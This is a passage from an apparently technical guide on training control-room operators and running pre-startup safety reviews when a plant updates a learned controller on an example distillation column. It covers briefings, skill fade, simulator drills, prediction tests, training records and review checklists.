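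The scheme borrows its structure from aviation, but aviation's experience gives it only limited support, because the FAA compares a few aircraft variants over years and engineers can normally list the differences between them. The column's controller gets a new version every quarter, and any list of what changed is always incomplete.

### Training load and how often to update

If each of the 20 operators on the example column spends two hours on every update, an update takes 40 operator-hours. Quarterly updates take 160 hours a year. Monthly updates would take 480, or 24 hours for each operator.

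Grading updates reduces the training time. Suppose four of the 12 monthly updates need the full two-hour session and the other eight need only a 30-minute briefing. The four take 160 hours and the eight take 80, for a total of 240, half as much as before. But a plant should not count on this saving in advance, because expecting most updates to be minor puts pressure on whoever grades them to rate them that way.

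The scheduling of training days may be a tighter limit than the number of training hours. Suppose a plant has five crews on a shift pattern that repeats every five weeks, with one training day per crew in each cycle. Training all the crews then takes five weeks, and the new version cannot go live until the last crew has finished. With monthly updates, the next version would arrive before the last crew had trained on the current one. Twelve updates would need 60 weeks of training, so the plant would fall about eight weeks behind each year.

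The plant could start training operators on one version before finishing training on the previous one, but they would then be learning about a version two steps ahead of the one they are running. Even with a single update, the crew that trains in the first week keeps supervising the old version for another month, and may confuse the two or forget the new one before it goes live. A short reminder on the first shift with the new version would help.

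With quarterly updates, crews spend five of the 13 weeks between updates training for the next version and have only one version to think about for the other eight. If updates came every five weeks, crews would always be training for the next version.

The problem is worse if operators cover more than one learned controller. Hatherley points out that copies of a system can diverge when each site retrains its own on local data. If the plant had a second, nearly identical column with its own retrained controller, an operator working on both would need to know how the controllers differ, even in a month with no update. Airlines call moving between similar aircraft mixed fleet flying, and the FAA's difference tables cover it. The plant could prepare the same kind of table for the two columns.

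Overtime sessions could train everyone within a week or two, which might be reasonable for an urgent update. But tired operators learn less, and a plant that needs overtime for retraining every month is updating its controller too often for its staff.

The usual alternative is to bundle updates. If the engineers combine three monthly changes into one quarterly release, training takes 160 hours a year instead of 480. Fewer releases also mean fewer accidental changes in behaviour. But a larger update is harder for operators to learn, and if the column behaves oddly afterwards, the engineers have more possible causes to investigate.

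Bundling also delays improvements. A change that is ready in the first month of the quarter waits two months, one from the second month waits one, and one from the third doesn't wait, so the average delay is a month. That hardly matters for a small saving in steam, but it does for a correction to a dangerous fault. Suppose the old version fails in one upset in ten because of a fault that the engineers now know how to fix. With five upsets a year, waiting two months gives about an 8% chance of an extra failure, in which only the operators and the interlock protect the column.

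The plant therefore needs a separate route for urgent fixes, with prompt training for all five crews. It may not need to release a new controller immediately, though. If the fault appears only above 95% feed, operators could switch to the PID loops above that level until the next quarterly release. This change also needs management of change (MOC) and training, but operators already know the PID loops, and the engineers can describe the change in one sentence.

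## Briefing and training operators, and testing what they understood

The example column's latest update is grade D, so each board operator spends two hours in a simulator before the new version goes live. The engineers' three-part record is too long to use at the console, so the trainers first reduce it to one page.

### The one-page briefing

A notice that reads "Column controller updated. Model performance improved" may be true, but it gives operators nothing to act on.

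A useful briefing might read as follows. The times, pressures and telephone number are invented, like the column.

| Heading | Text |
|---|---|
| What is different | Above 90% feed, the reflux valve sits 5 to 12 points further open than before. If cooling water fails, the controller raises reflux first and cuts steam later. The old version cut steam at once. In 20 simulated failures, the steam valve began to close 20 to 60 seconds after the low-flow alarm. |
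| What the controller cannot do | It moves only the steam and reflux valves. It cannot open the reflux valve beyond 80% or restart a cooling-water pump. It gives no warning when conditions are unlike those it was trained on. |
| What we don't know | For 259 minutes of last month's data, this version asks for clearly different moves from the old one and we cannot explain why. Dates and conditions are in the folder at the console. We have not tested two faults at once. The cooling-water times come from the simulator, not the column. |
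| Signs of trouble | The reflux valve is further open than you are used to, but feed is below 90%. Either valve stays at its limit for five minutes. The steam valve opens while pressure is rising. |
| When to take over | After a low cooling-water alarm, if the steam valve has not begun to close within 90 seconds or pressure reaches 9 bar. At any other time, if pressure is moving away from normal and you cannot say why. You do not need permission. |
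| How to take over | Switch to the PID loops, then lower the steam by hand. The PID loops will not do this for you. |
| Whom to call | The shift supervisor, then the on-call control engineer on 4417, day or night. Take over first and call afterwards. |

The 90-second limit is based on the simulator, where the pressure takes about four minutes to reach the interlock's limit of 10 bar if nobody cuts the steam. Waiting 90 seconds gives the controller time to respond as it did in the tests and leaves the operator two and a half minutes. The real column may heat up faster than the simulated one, which would leave the operator less time, so the briefing also sets a pressure limit.

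Operators could instead take over at every loss of cooling water. That rule would be easier to learn, and they wouldn't have to judge whether a late steam cut is late enough to worry about. But the column would then rely on one person acting promptly every time, and HSE's working assumption is that people fail to do so about one time in ten. The plant should try both rules in the simulator before choosing between them.

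The trainers should also look for consequences that the engineers' record does not state. For example, a reflux valve that used to sit at 65% when feed was high may now sit at 77%, three points below its hard limit of 80%. The controller then has less room to respond to a further disturbance, and operators need to know that before they see the valve stop at its limit.

### How manual skill fades

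Operators who take over have to be able to run the column themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why automation makes this harder. Manual control depends on a feel for how far to move a valve and when, and people lose that feel without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth moves, but after months of watching an automatic controller, the same operator may make it swing around the target as an inexperienced one would. It is then hard to tell whether a swinging pressure indicates a fault or only a clumsy valve move. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has already gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual.

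Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of it. An operator who takes over during an upset doesn't have that time. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. As the column's condenser fouls, the controller might open the reflux valve a little further each week, and the pressure would look normal until the valve reached its limit.

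Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and doesn't measure how fast skill fades. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, measured this in three studies with 240 engineering students. The students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated waste-water plant. Starting it took at least 13 steps, done in the right order within three or four minutes. A week later, three groups in each study had a refresher of about half an hour and a fourth had none. In the third week, everyone started the plant again without help. The table gives the average output in that test, in litres.

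| Task | No refresher | Written exercises | One test run | Four practice runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps | 83 | 113 | 135 | 207 |
| Later steps depend on a temperature | 19 | 1 | 160 | 106 |
| Two sequences at once | 44 | 157 | 159 | 294 |

In the fixed-order task, the students without a refresher produced 337 litres in the first week and a quarter of that in the third. The output of the group with four practice runs fell only from 329 litres to 207. Part of each drop comes from the scoring, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best run in the first week with their first run in the third. The scoring does not explain the gap between the groups, since it was the same for everyone.

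The written exercises failed completely in the task where the later steps depended on a temperature. Students listed the steps, put them in order and found errors in a written sequence, but then produced less than a litre on average. Responding to a loss of cooling water is similar, because the right action depends on how the controller and the pressure respond first. A plant should not rely on reading and a quiz to prepare operators for it.

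These students were forgetting a skill they had only just learned. Operators with years of manual experience probably lose theirs more slowly, but newer operators may never have had it. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. *Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!* (Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge, 2025), a German report on refresher training, summarises recent field research in chemical production which found that younger staff often had too little direct experience of the plant to build the knowledge they would need in unusual situations.

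The same report describes a trial with apprentice chemical technicians at Merck, with 24 in the final analysis. All of them trained on a reactor in virtual reality, and a few weeks later about half repeated the emergency part. In the final test, the apprentices had two minutes to stop an overheating container from exploding. Those who had repeated the exercise took 16 seconds on average, and the others took 38. The times in the refreshed group were also much closer together, which matters because the slowest operator may be the one on shift. But the trial was small, the result only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test, and the refresher had included the same emergency. The trial shows that people respond faster to an emergency they have rehearsed recently, but not whether they would respond faster to a new one.

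Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising a review of the research, likewise reports that even minor refreshers have an effect. Yet Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, say that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. The PSM standard legally requires a refresher at least every three years, which is a much longer interval than the few weeks in these experiments.

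Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. On the example column, that could mean half an hour in fallback mode while conditions are steady. With 12-hour shifts, the learned controller would be off about 4% of the time. Even if it raises throughput by 2%, as Big West's refinery reported for its own controller, the plant would lose less than 0.1% of its output. With 730 shifts a year and 20 operators, each operator would get a turn about every ten days. Running on the PID loops keeps operators familiar with them, but the loops still move the valves, so operators need the simulator to practice moving valves by hand during an upset.

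### The simulator session

OSHA recommends writing measurable training goals before training starts, including what trainees must do, under what conditions, and what counts as acceptable. For this update, the goal might be: "After a simulated loss of cooling water at 95% feed, the operator decides within the 90-second limit whether to take over, and keeps the pressure below 10 bar without help."

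The operators spend the first 15 minutes on the briefing and the next 25 on situations where the old and new versions differ. The trainer pauses each run just before the controller responds and asks the operators what it will do. The operators then watch the new version respond, followed by the old one from the same starting point. They say their predictions aloud because operators who only watch can easily feel afterwards that the response was obvious.

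The trainer then runs upsets for 35 minutes without announcing what will happen or when. In one, the steam valve sticks open while the controller works normally, so an operator who blames the controller and only switches it off will not solve the problem. In another, the new version handles a feed surge well and the operator should leave it alone. The trainer should record needless takeovers as well as late ones, since operators would learn to switch the controller off at the first odd movement if every run ended in a controller failure.

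Nobody can describe all of the controller's behaviour. Bainbridge wrote that "No one can be taught about unknown properties of the system", but that people can practise solving problems with the information they have. She therefore recommended training in general strategies for extreme situations instead of specific responses. On the column, the trainer can override the simulated controller and make it behave strangely, such as by slowly closing the reflux valve while the feed is steady. The engineers don't need to know whether the real controller would ever do this. The operator practises noticing that the valve position doesn't fit the conditions, checking for an equipment fault, and taking over if the pressure starts to move.

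Trainers should deliberately make the controller fail only in the simulator. Bainbridge warned that making a live automatic system fail more often, to keep people alert, would destroy their trust in it.

In the next 25 minutes, the operator switches off the controller in the middle of an upset, lowers the steam by hand, steadies the column on the PID loops and keeps it steady in this fallback mode for 15 minutes. Testing only whether the operator can press the switch would not show whether they can run the column. The last 20 minutes are for a prediction test.

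Operators are more alert in a simulator session than on a normal shift because they know something is about to go wrong. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An operator may take much longer to notice a problem at three in the morning after six quiet weeks, so the plant should treat response times from the simulator as the best it can expect. Running a new version of the controller in advisory mode first also lets operators get to know its recommendations under ordinary conditions.

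### When the controller and the operators learn from the same simulator

Many plants would train operators on the simulator that trained the controller, because it exists and the new version of the controller already runs in it. Suppose this simulator leaves out liquid flooding the column's condenser. The controller was never trained on flooding, so its response is unpredictable. The operators have never seen flooding either, and the simulator may have taught them that more reflux always lowers the pressure. They could wait for the controller's usual increase in reflux to work, even though it can't during flooding.

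If the controller and the operators have learned the same mistake, every test would still look good, because the new version would pass its simulated upsets and the operators would predict its moves correctly. The calculation for grading updates assumed that operators successfully intervene in nine in ten of the failures they are watching for. That rate is too high when they share the controller's mistake.

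Engineers at Shell's Scotford site in Canada used partly separate models to train and test a learned controller. The software supplier AVEVA reports that they trained it on a cut-down simulation of a distillation column, then tested it on a version of the operator training simulator and compared its performance with that of operators. AVEVA calls the results highly satisfactory in most cases. Testing on a fuller model can expose errors caused by the smaller model's simplifications, but it is less likely to expose errors in equations that both models share.

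The example plant could get more independence by using an older training simulator built by different people, even if it is less detailed. Bainbridge noted that a very primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, although fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Trainers can also replay the plant's past upsets from stored data, pausing to ask operators what they would do next. The recording shows how the real column behaved, including anything the simulator leaves out, but it cannot show what would have happened after a different move.

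Operators should know where the simulator is unreliable. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) recommends stating such limits explicitly. Its learned simulator predicted ammonium, nitrate and oxygen better than assuming they would stay constant, over the whole forecast period, but did not do so for nitrous oxide or suspended solids. For the column, the trainers might tell operators that the simulator reproduces temperatures well but that nobody has checked its pressure predictions after a loss of cooling water. The trainers should also ask experienced operators, who can often identify other limits.

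### A prediction test

At the end of the session, each operator answers 20 questions about what the new version will do. Each question describes a situation and offers three possible responses. For example:

Feed is at 95% and the cooling-water flow suddenly halves. What does the controller do in the first 15 seconds?

- It starts closing the steam valve.
- It opens the reflux valve further and leaves the steam valve where it is.
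- It leaves both valves where they are.

The middle answer is correct for the new version, and the top one describes the old version. The pass mark is 15. An operator who guesses has a one-in-three chance on each question, so the probability of passing is:

$$P(X\ge 15)=\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{20-k}\approx 0.0002$$

That is about one in 6,000. But few operators will guess blindly. An operator who can rule out one wrong answer to each question and guesses between the other two will pass about 2% of the time.

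Relying on knowledge of the old version is a more serious problem. If both versions respond the same way in 15 of the 20 situations, an operator who has never seen the briefing can pass. The trainers should choose about 12 situations where the versions differ and include the old response among the wrong answers. An operator who knows only the old version then scores 8. The other eight situations, where nothing has changed, help identify operators who expect a difference everywhere.

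A pass mark of 15 out of 20 could also let an operator pass after missing every question about one upset. If four questions are about cooling water, an operator could get them all wrong and still score 16. The plant should require correct answers to all four, whatever the total score.

A pass is also only a rough measure of knowledge. An operator who would predict 60% of such situations correctly in the long run has about a one-in-eight chance of scoring 15 or more. With three attempts at fresh questions, that chance rises to about one in three. Anyone who fails should therefore practise the situations they got wrong before trying again. The trainers need a larger bank of questions, since the five crews train over five weeks and will talk to each other.

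The answers come from the simulator, so even a perfect score shows only that the operator can predict the simulated controller. The score doesn't cover the 259 unexplained states, because no one could write an answer key for them. It also doesn't show that the operator would notice the upset in time or could run the column afterwards. Each operator also needs to demonstrate handling an upset, as grade D requires.

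### Whether explanations help

Engineers may also want to explain why the controller behaves as it does, for example with a chart of the inputs that most affected a move. One reason, given in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, is that operators may be reluctant to accept a controller that runs the plant very differently from the conventional one they know, even if it performs well. But an explanation can make operators more willing to accept a controller without helping them predict what it will do, which on a hazardous process could be worse than giving no explanation.

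No published experiment appears to have tested explanations of a learned controller on working board operators. The closest evidence is about advice from AI systems. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handle three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. Another also had an AI system that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the recovery steps.

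The group with AI support reacted and recovered faster in the two simpler faults. In the hardest fault, where the reactor risked overheating and alarms flooded the screen, the only significant difference was that this group acknowledged more alarms. A simpler aid, prioritising the alarms, may have helped more with that fault. It reduced errors in an earlier comparison in the same experiment, although that result was much weaker statistically, and the researchers ran dozens of comparisons.

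Bainbridge predicted that people following a computer's advice would react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves. On the simpler faults, the students who received advice reacted faster, perhaps because students have few routines for advice to interrupt. The system also told people what to do, whereas an explanation of the column's controller would leave the operator to decide. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes another advice system for control rooms. It combines reinforcement learning with a decision diagram that uses expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations, so its results would not transfer directly to a purely learned policy either.

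People's own opinions are a poor guide to whether an explanation or a training session has worked, as Amitai and Amir's Frogger test also showed. In the Merck trial, the apprentices who had refresher training rated the training about as useful as the others did (3.1 against 3.2 out of 5), but shortly afterwards they handled the emergency in less than half the time the others took.

To check whether an explanation improves operators' predictions or only their confidence, the plant can ask them to mark each answer in the prediction test as "sure" or "unsure". Half of each crew sees the explanation before the test and the other half sees it afterwards, so everyone has seen it before the new version goes live. Suppose both halves average 16 correct answers, but those who saw the explanation first mark three of their four mistakes as "sure", while the others mark only one. The explanation has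 then raised confidence without improving prediction, and the trainers should drop or rewrite it. With ten people in each half, one update can reveal only a large difference, so the plant should combine results from several updates.

### Absent operators, maintenance staff and contractors

Some operators will miss their crew's session because of illness, leave or a shift swap. The plant should keep a list of who has trained on which version and have the DCS check it at login. An operator who isn't on the list for the current version cannot run the column with the learned controller on. If nobody else is available, the column can run on the PID loops for that shift, as long as the operator has kept in practice with fallback mode. The plant then has no need to rush someone through a five-minute briefing at the start of a night shift.

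An operator who is away for six months will miss at least one update and possibly two. The plant can take that person off the list of column operators until they have trained on the current version. The PSM standard doesn't cover this case, but the arrangement is consistent with its purpose, since it keeps anyone from operating a changed process without training.

The crew that trains a month before the new version goes live could run a ten-minute simulated loss of cooling water as a reminder on its first shift. This would probably help more than rereading the briefing.

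Maintenance workers need a short notice about their own tasks. If the new version of the controller uses a temperature reading that the old one ignored, the instrument technicians' notice could say, "Before you take the column's top temperature transmitter out of service, ask the board operator to switch to the PID loops. Tell the operator when it is back in service." Asking the technicians what must happen before they disconnect the transmitter is enough to check that they have understood.

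Contractors are harder to reach because the person who calibrates the transmitter in March may not have been on site when the update went live in January. The plant can attach the notice to the work permit for that transmitter, so that anyone who asks to work on it sees the notice. OSHA recommends using permits for nonroutine work in process areas, telling operators when the work is finished, and training workers in a language they know. Contractors who work on the control system itself need more than a notice, since at Bayer a contractor had left the treater's circulation interlock in bypass.

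### Training records

Besides the details that the PSM standard requires for initial and refresher training, each record has to identify the controller version, because "trained on the column controller" means little when the controller changes every quarter. One operator's record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operator | R. Lindqvist, crew C |
| Controller version | 14; previously trained on 13 |
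| Training | Two-hour simulator session, 12 March; simulator version 6 |
| Prediction test | 17 of 20; all four cooling-water questions correct |
| Upset handled without help | Loss of cooling water. Took over after 80 seconds; peak pressure 9.3 bar |
| Errors | One needless takeover during a feed surge. Repeated the exercise and left the controller on |
| Assessed by | M. Okafor, who did not work on the update |

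The record should include the simulator version so that, if engineers later find an error in the simulator, they can tell whose training it affected. It should also include the mistakes operators made on the test, because a record showing only that all 20 operators passed could mean that the training was excellent or that the test was too easy. Operators will hide their uncertainty if managers use the results to discipline them, so the plant should decide beforehand to use the results only for training.

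The trainers should also look at the results for each question. If one operator in 20 gets a question wrong, that operator needs more practice. If 14 do, the fault is probably in the briefing, and the trainers should rewrite it and retest everyone on that point. If operators still can't predict the response after a second attempt, the briefing may give a simple rule for something that depends on conditions the engineers haven't identified. The engineers should then go back to the behaviour comparison to look for a better description. If they don't find one, they should move that response to the briefing's list of unknowns.

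## Carrying out the pre-startup safety review

Once all five crews have trained on version 14 of the example column's controller, the plant can complete its pre-startup safety review (PSSR). The update needs a PSSR because version 14 cuts steam later than version 13 does when cooling water fails, so the plant has to correct its written evaluation of that upset. The review has to be finished before version 14 makes its first move in closed loop, so the column runs on version 13 until then.

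The PSM standard requires a plant to confirm four things about a modified process: the equipment matches its design specifications, procedures are in place and adequate, the change has met the management of change (MOC) requirements, and everyone involved in operating the process has completed training. These requirements are easier to apply to a new pump than to a retrained neural network, so the plant has to work out what counts as evidence for each one.

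Plants have few model checklists to copy. OSHA removed the inspection checklist from its enforcement directive, according to the occupational health association AIHA (2024). A handbook for US Department of Energy contractors, DOE (2004), includes a sample checklist several pages long, but its control-system items concern alarm settings, control loops and screen graphics.

Guidance on AI in plant control is newer and not binding. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, covers AI in computers that control physical equipment. It advises plants to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The example column runs in closed loop, so its MOC file should state why the plant accepts that risk.

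The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the Indian edition of an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It describes methods but sets no requirements, and a series that will set them is in preparation. Part 1 will cover conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, as the column's interlock does, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. The comment period for a draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples, closed in April 2026.

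### Checking that the installed controller is the approved one

Reviewers can test a conventional controller against a specification of what it should do, but nobody writes one for a learned controller. The team can still make the narrower check that the plant has installed the same controller that the engineers compared and the managers approved, with the same inputs, hard limits and fallback mode.

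In the simplest check, the team compares the fingerprint of the file on the plant's control computer with the one in the MOC approval. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents, so changing a single weight in the network changes the code. The right file can still behave differently on different software, so the team then replays a few hundred recorded states on that computer and checks that the requested valve positions match the engineers' results.

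The controller's inputs need a separate check. Suppose the controller expects the feed as a percentage of a design rate of 50 tonnes an hour, but the DCS sends it in tonnes an hour. At 95% feed, the controller would receive 47.5 and act as though the column were running at less than half load. Chemical Processing's *Perform A Proper Pre-Startup Safety Review* (2018) describes a comparable mistake with a machine shipped from Europe to the United States. Its motor was still set to 50 Hz from preliminary tests instead of the 60 Hz it needed. The motor ran slowly, the process shut down at high temperature, and steps staff took while cooling it led to a fireball explosion.

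To test the hard limits, the operator first puts the column on its PID loops. A technician then sends a simulated request for 95% reflux to the limit logic and checks that the logic outputs 80%. The valve doesn't move, because it is taking its signal from the PID loops.

The team should also confirm that version 14 cannot keep learning after it goes live. The report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted includes an example scheme that grades AI by its effect on safety functions. The column's controller fits level C, which covers AI that is outside a safety function but can affect it indirectly, such as by changing how often an interlock has to act. The scheme allows level C AI to learn only during development. If version 14 adjusted its own weights in service, the behaviour comparison and the operators' briefing would soon be out of date.

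### Testing the fallback mode

CISA recommends testing AI in stages, first on simple test systems and later on realistic ones that include real control hardware, before testing it on the live plant. The behaviour comparison is an early stage. For the PSSR, the plant also needs a test copy of its DCS connected to a simulated column, because errors in wiring, timing and switching don't show up when the controller runs on an engineer's computer.

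The fallback mode needs a test even though the update did not change it, because the new version leaves the column in a different state. At high feed, the reflux valve may now sit at 77% instead of 65%. If the PID loop starts from the last position it stored, the valve could jump 12 percentage points when the operator switches to fallback, possibly during an upset. A test at 80% feed would not reveal this jump, because both versions set the valve to the same position there.

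Pressure keeps rising for a while after anyone cuts the steam, so the fallback mode has to take over while it can still reach a safe state. The Bureau of Indian Standards text makes the same point about back-up controllers in general. The team should therefore test the switch above 90% feed and at 9 bar, the pressure given in the briefing for operators to take over. In both tests, an operator should then lower the steam by hand, following the briefing.

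### Procedures for enabling, overriding and losing the controller

The procedure for enabling the controller should state who may do it, under what conditions, and what to watch in the first few minutes. The procedure for overriding it should cover partial overrides. If an operator takes manual control of the reflux valve but leaves the steam valve under the controller, the column may behave in ways that were not covered in the controller's training. Unless the engineers have tested that arrangement, the procedure should require operators to take manual control of both valves.

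The controller can also fail while it is switched on. Its computer may stop, or it may keep sending the same request, which is harder to notice because the signal looks normal. On the example column, the DCS should sound an alarm and switch to the PID loops if it receives no fresh request for ten seconds. The team can try both faults on the test system.

CISA asks plants to set thresholds for returning to conventional control and to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their existing safety procedures. The 90-second and 9-bar limits therefore belong in the emergency procedure for a loss of cooling water as well as in the briefing.

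DOE's test for an adequate procedure is that the least experienced operator allowed to work unsupervised should be able to run the unit from it. The team can check this by watching the newest board operator follow the draft at a test console. This takes perhaps an hour and would catch the kind of error that Bayer's reviewers missed when they ticked "yes" for procedures written for the old control system.

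### Closed MOC actions

An MOC action is closed when someone has written down the result and the person responsible has accepted it. For version 14, one action is to correct the evaluation of a cooling-water loss. That action closes when a process safety engineer approves the new text.

Another action is to investigate the 259 unexplained states. It closes when a named manager accepts what remains unexplained. An entry that reads "Investigated" isn't enough, because the engineers' record already covers what they tried. If no manager accepts what remains, the action stays open and goes to whoever decides on startup, as the next section describes.

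Each action also needs an owner. In the trade magazine Hydrocarbon Processing, Khan describes an explosion after a review that missed critical valves. The reviewers had raised a few issues but had not properly assigned them to anyone. DOE recommends a tracking system so that a plant doesn't operate with unresolved issues that significantly reduce safety.

### Training for every affected person

AIChE's sample procedure lets the review team treat training as complete once the management of change (MOC) form is signed. That is too weak for a learned controller, because the signature doesn't show which version of the controller people trained on. The team should read the training records.

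The review should also check that the list of people to be trained is complete. DOE includes supervisors who interpret operating procedures for others. The column's briefing tells operators to call the shift supervisor, so the five supervisors need the training too, bringing the control-room total to 25. The Nevada Division of Environmental Protection's *Pre-Startup Safety Review Program* (2016), an audit checklist, has auditors check whether a plant's procedure requires training for maintenance staff before they work on a changed process, sets criteria for training and testing, and names who is responsible.

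Operators may have forgotten their training even when the records are in order. DOE requires interviews with key personnel as part of the physical examination, and the team can use these to check what a few operators on shift remember. A reviewer might ask, "Cooling water has just failed at 95% feed. What will the controller do, and when would you take over?" CISA recommends teaching staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, so the reviewer could also ask which instruments would show that the controller was acting on a bad reading.

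### Who should be on the team

AIChE's sample procedure requires at least one person besides the leader, and DOE's minimum is expertise in design and process safety. The example column's team has five members:

- a process safety engineer, who leads
- a board operator from crew B
- the control engineer who retrained the controller
- an instrument technician, who does the field checks
- a data scientist from another site, who questions the model's evidence

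The California Labor Code requires board operators to take part, stating that pre-startup reviews "shall include knowledgeable operating employees". Operators know how people actually use the console, and they can tell whether an instruction will make sense during a night shift.

The control engineer answers questions and should not be the only person to sign for the controller's tests. The data scientist must be able to challenge the engineer's answers. The report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards lists four things to assess in a simulator: whether it suits the purpose, whether it can reveal the faults that matter, whether it was built correctly, and how closely it matches the real world. For version 14, the evidence on the last point is weak because nobody has checked the simulator's pressure predictions against a real loss of cooling water. The data scientist should also ask whether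 any of the simulated upsets used as evidence were also used to train the controller. A plant without a data scientist can hire a consultant, as Chemical Processing suggests for missing expertise, but the supplier's engineer shouldn't fill this role.

The review leader needs the authority to delay startup and the character to resist pressure. In AIChE's sample, the MOC coordinator or someone the coordinator chooses leads the review. For a learned controller, someone with no stake in the update is a better choice, since the coordinator may have spent months preparing it.

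### The order of work

*The PATH to Safe START-up*, an AIChE paper, proposes planning the review backwards from a safe startup. Version 14 of the controller is due to go live on April 1. The five crews train one week apart, so the engineers have to finish it before the end of February.

| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| 19 February | The engineers freeze version 14 and finish the behaviour comparison. The leader writes the review plan |
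| 26 February to 26 March | The crews train, one a week |
| 27 March | The team reads the MOC file, the procedures and the training records |
| 30 March | The team does its field checks and interviews, with version 14 loaded but inactive |
| 31 March | The team meets, sorts any open items, and signs or refuses to sign |
| 1 April | The technician repeats the checks on the file and the bypasses. The area manager authorises startup, and a board operator enables the controller |

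As DOE asks, the plan should state the scope and objectives, the team members and their qualifications, the action items, and who is responsible for each. According to AIChE's *Introduction to Operational Readiness*, a review ends either with authorisation to start or with a list of actions that must be completed first. In AIChE's sample procedure, the area manager gives the final authorisation, but only after the team has signed.

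Repeating the checks on the last morning takes a few minutes. An engineer could have loaded a different file or bypassed an interlock since March 30, and the signatures would not show the change.

### A completed checklist

The team fills in this checklist at its meeting on March 31. The checklist has a column for evidence, so nobody can answer an item with only a tick.

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
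|---|---|---|
| Is the installed file the approved one? | Its fingerprint matches the MOC approval, which the managers renewed on 10 March. Replay of 300 states on the control computer matches the engineers' results | Yes |
| Are the inputs right? | The technician compared all 14 inputs and their units with the DCS | Yes |
| Do the hard limits work? | A false request for 95% reflux came out as 80%. The steam limit also held | Yes |
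| Are the interlocks active? | No bypasses on 30 March. The pressure interlock passed its last full test in January | Yes |
| Does fallback mode work? | At 95% feed on the test system, the reflux valve moved less than one point at the switch. The DCS detected a stopped controller and a frozen one | Yes |
| Are the procedures adequate? | The newest board operator followed all three. One screen name was wrong, and the trainers corrected it | Yes |
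| Are the MOC actions closed? | Eleven of 12. The last is a clean copy of the revised evaluation, and a marked-up copy is already in the file | Yes, one to follow |
| Have all operators and supervisors trained? | All 25 records name version 14 and show a pass. Crews A and B trained before 10 March | No |
| Have maintenance staff trained? | All six instrument technicians answered the question about the temperature transmitter | Yes |

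The board operator on the team notices that the emergency procedure gives a limit of 90 seconds, but crew B learned 130. The training item had looked like a "yes" because all 25 people passed and every record has the right version number.

The control engineer explains that on March 9, after crews A and B had trained, the engineers corrected an error in how the controller read the cooling-water flow. They reran the behaviour comparison and the managers approved the new file, but everyone regarded it as a correction and kept the number 14. With the new file, the steam valve begins to close 20 to 60 seconds after the alarm, instead of 60 to 100. The trainers changed the briefing for the remaining crews and emailed the new limit to crews A and B, but nobody checked whether they had read it.

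In a real loss of cooling water, those eight operators might wait 40 seconds too long. Based on the simulation, that would leave them 110 seconds instead of 150 to act before the pressure reached the interlock's limit. They might take over sooner if the pressure reached 9 bar, but they have trained on a controller the plant no longer intends to use.

The answer must therefore be "no", and the team doesn't sign. Crews A and B and their supervisors can practise with the corrected file and retake the cooling-water questions on the crews' next training days, April 2 and April 9. Startup moves to April 10. From then on, the plant records the file's fingerprint in each training record to distinguish between files with the same version number.

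### What can wait until after startup

AIChE's sample procedure sorts open items by their effect on safety. Before startup, the plant has to resolve anything that could cause a release, any apparent unsafe condition, and any MOC item it marked as required. Other items can wait until after startup, such as issuing a clean copy of a drawing already marked up by hand with the change.

Sandia's *Management of Change* (2011), a set of training slides from a US national laboratory, is stricter. It suggests finishing every follow-up item before restarting, even painting and signs, with marked-up drawings as a possible exception. This can be expensive when a plant has shut down for new equipment, because the plant loses production each day it waits. Waiting costs much less for a controller update, because the column keeps running on version 13 and the plant loses only the improvement version 14 would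 have brought in those few days. The stricter rule is therefore a reasonable default for learned controllers, unless the old version has a dangerous fault that the new one corrects.

For version 14, only the clean copy of the evaluation can wait until after startup. The process safety engineer is responsible for it, and it is due on April 30. An item should not be deferred if missing its due date would be a good reason to switch the controller off.

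### A short form for small updates

A full review every quarter may be excessive for minor retraining. DOE recommends scaling the review to the hazard and complexity of the change, and under AIChE's readiness guidance, one person may be enough for a simple startup.

AIChE's sample procedure has a short form for simple modifications. Its guideline is that a plant can use the form if the MOC hazard review did not need a full process hazard analysis. Almost every retraining would qualify on that basis, including version 14, which changes how the column behaves in its most dangerous upset. A plant with learned controllers needs a narrower rule. On the example column, the team may use the short form only if all of these are true:

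- the inputs, outputs, hard limits and software are unchanged
- the behaviour comparison found no different response in any simulated upset
- the update has retraining grade A or B
- no MOC action is open

Two people, one of them a board operator, carry out the short review. They still check the file, the limits, the bypasses, the fallback mode and the training records, but they don't need the interviews or the full meeting.

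Chemical Processing describes a plant that replaced a circuit board with an updated version but treated the change as a like-for-like swap. Nobody held a PSSR, so nobody noticed that several critical interlocks had stopped working. The plant damaged a shaft and lost eight to ten weeks of production. A supplier's software patch could disable a safeguard in the same way, so the short form still includes tests of the limits and the fallback mode.

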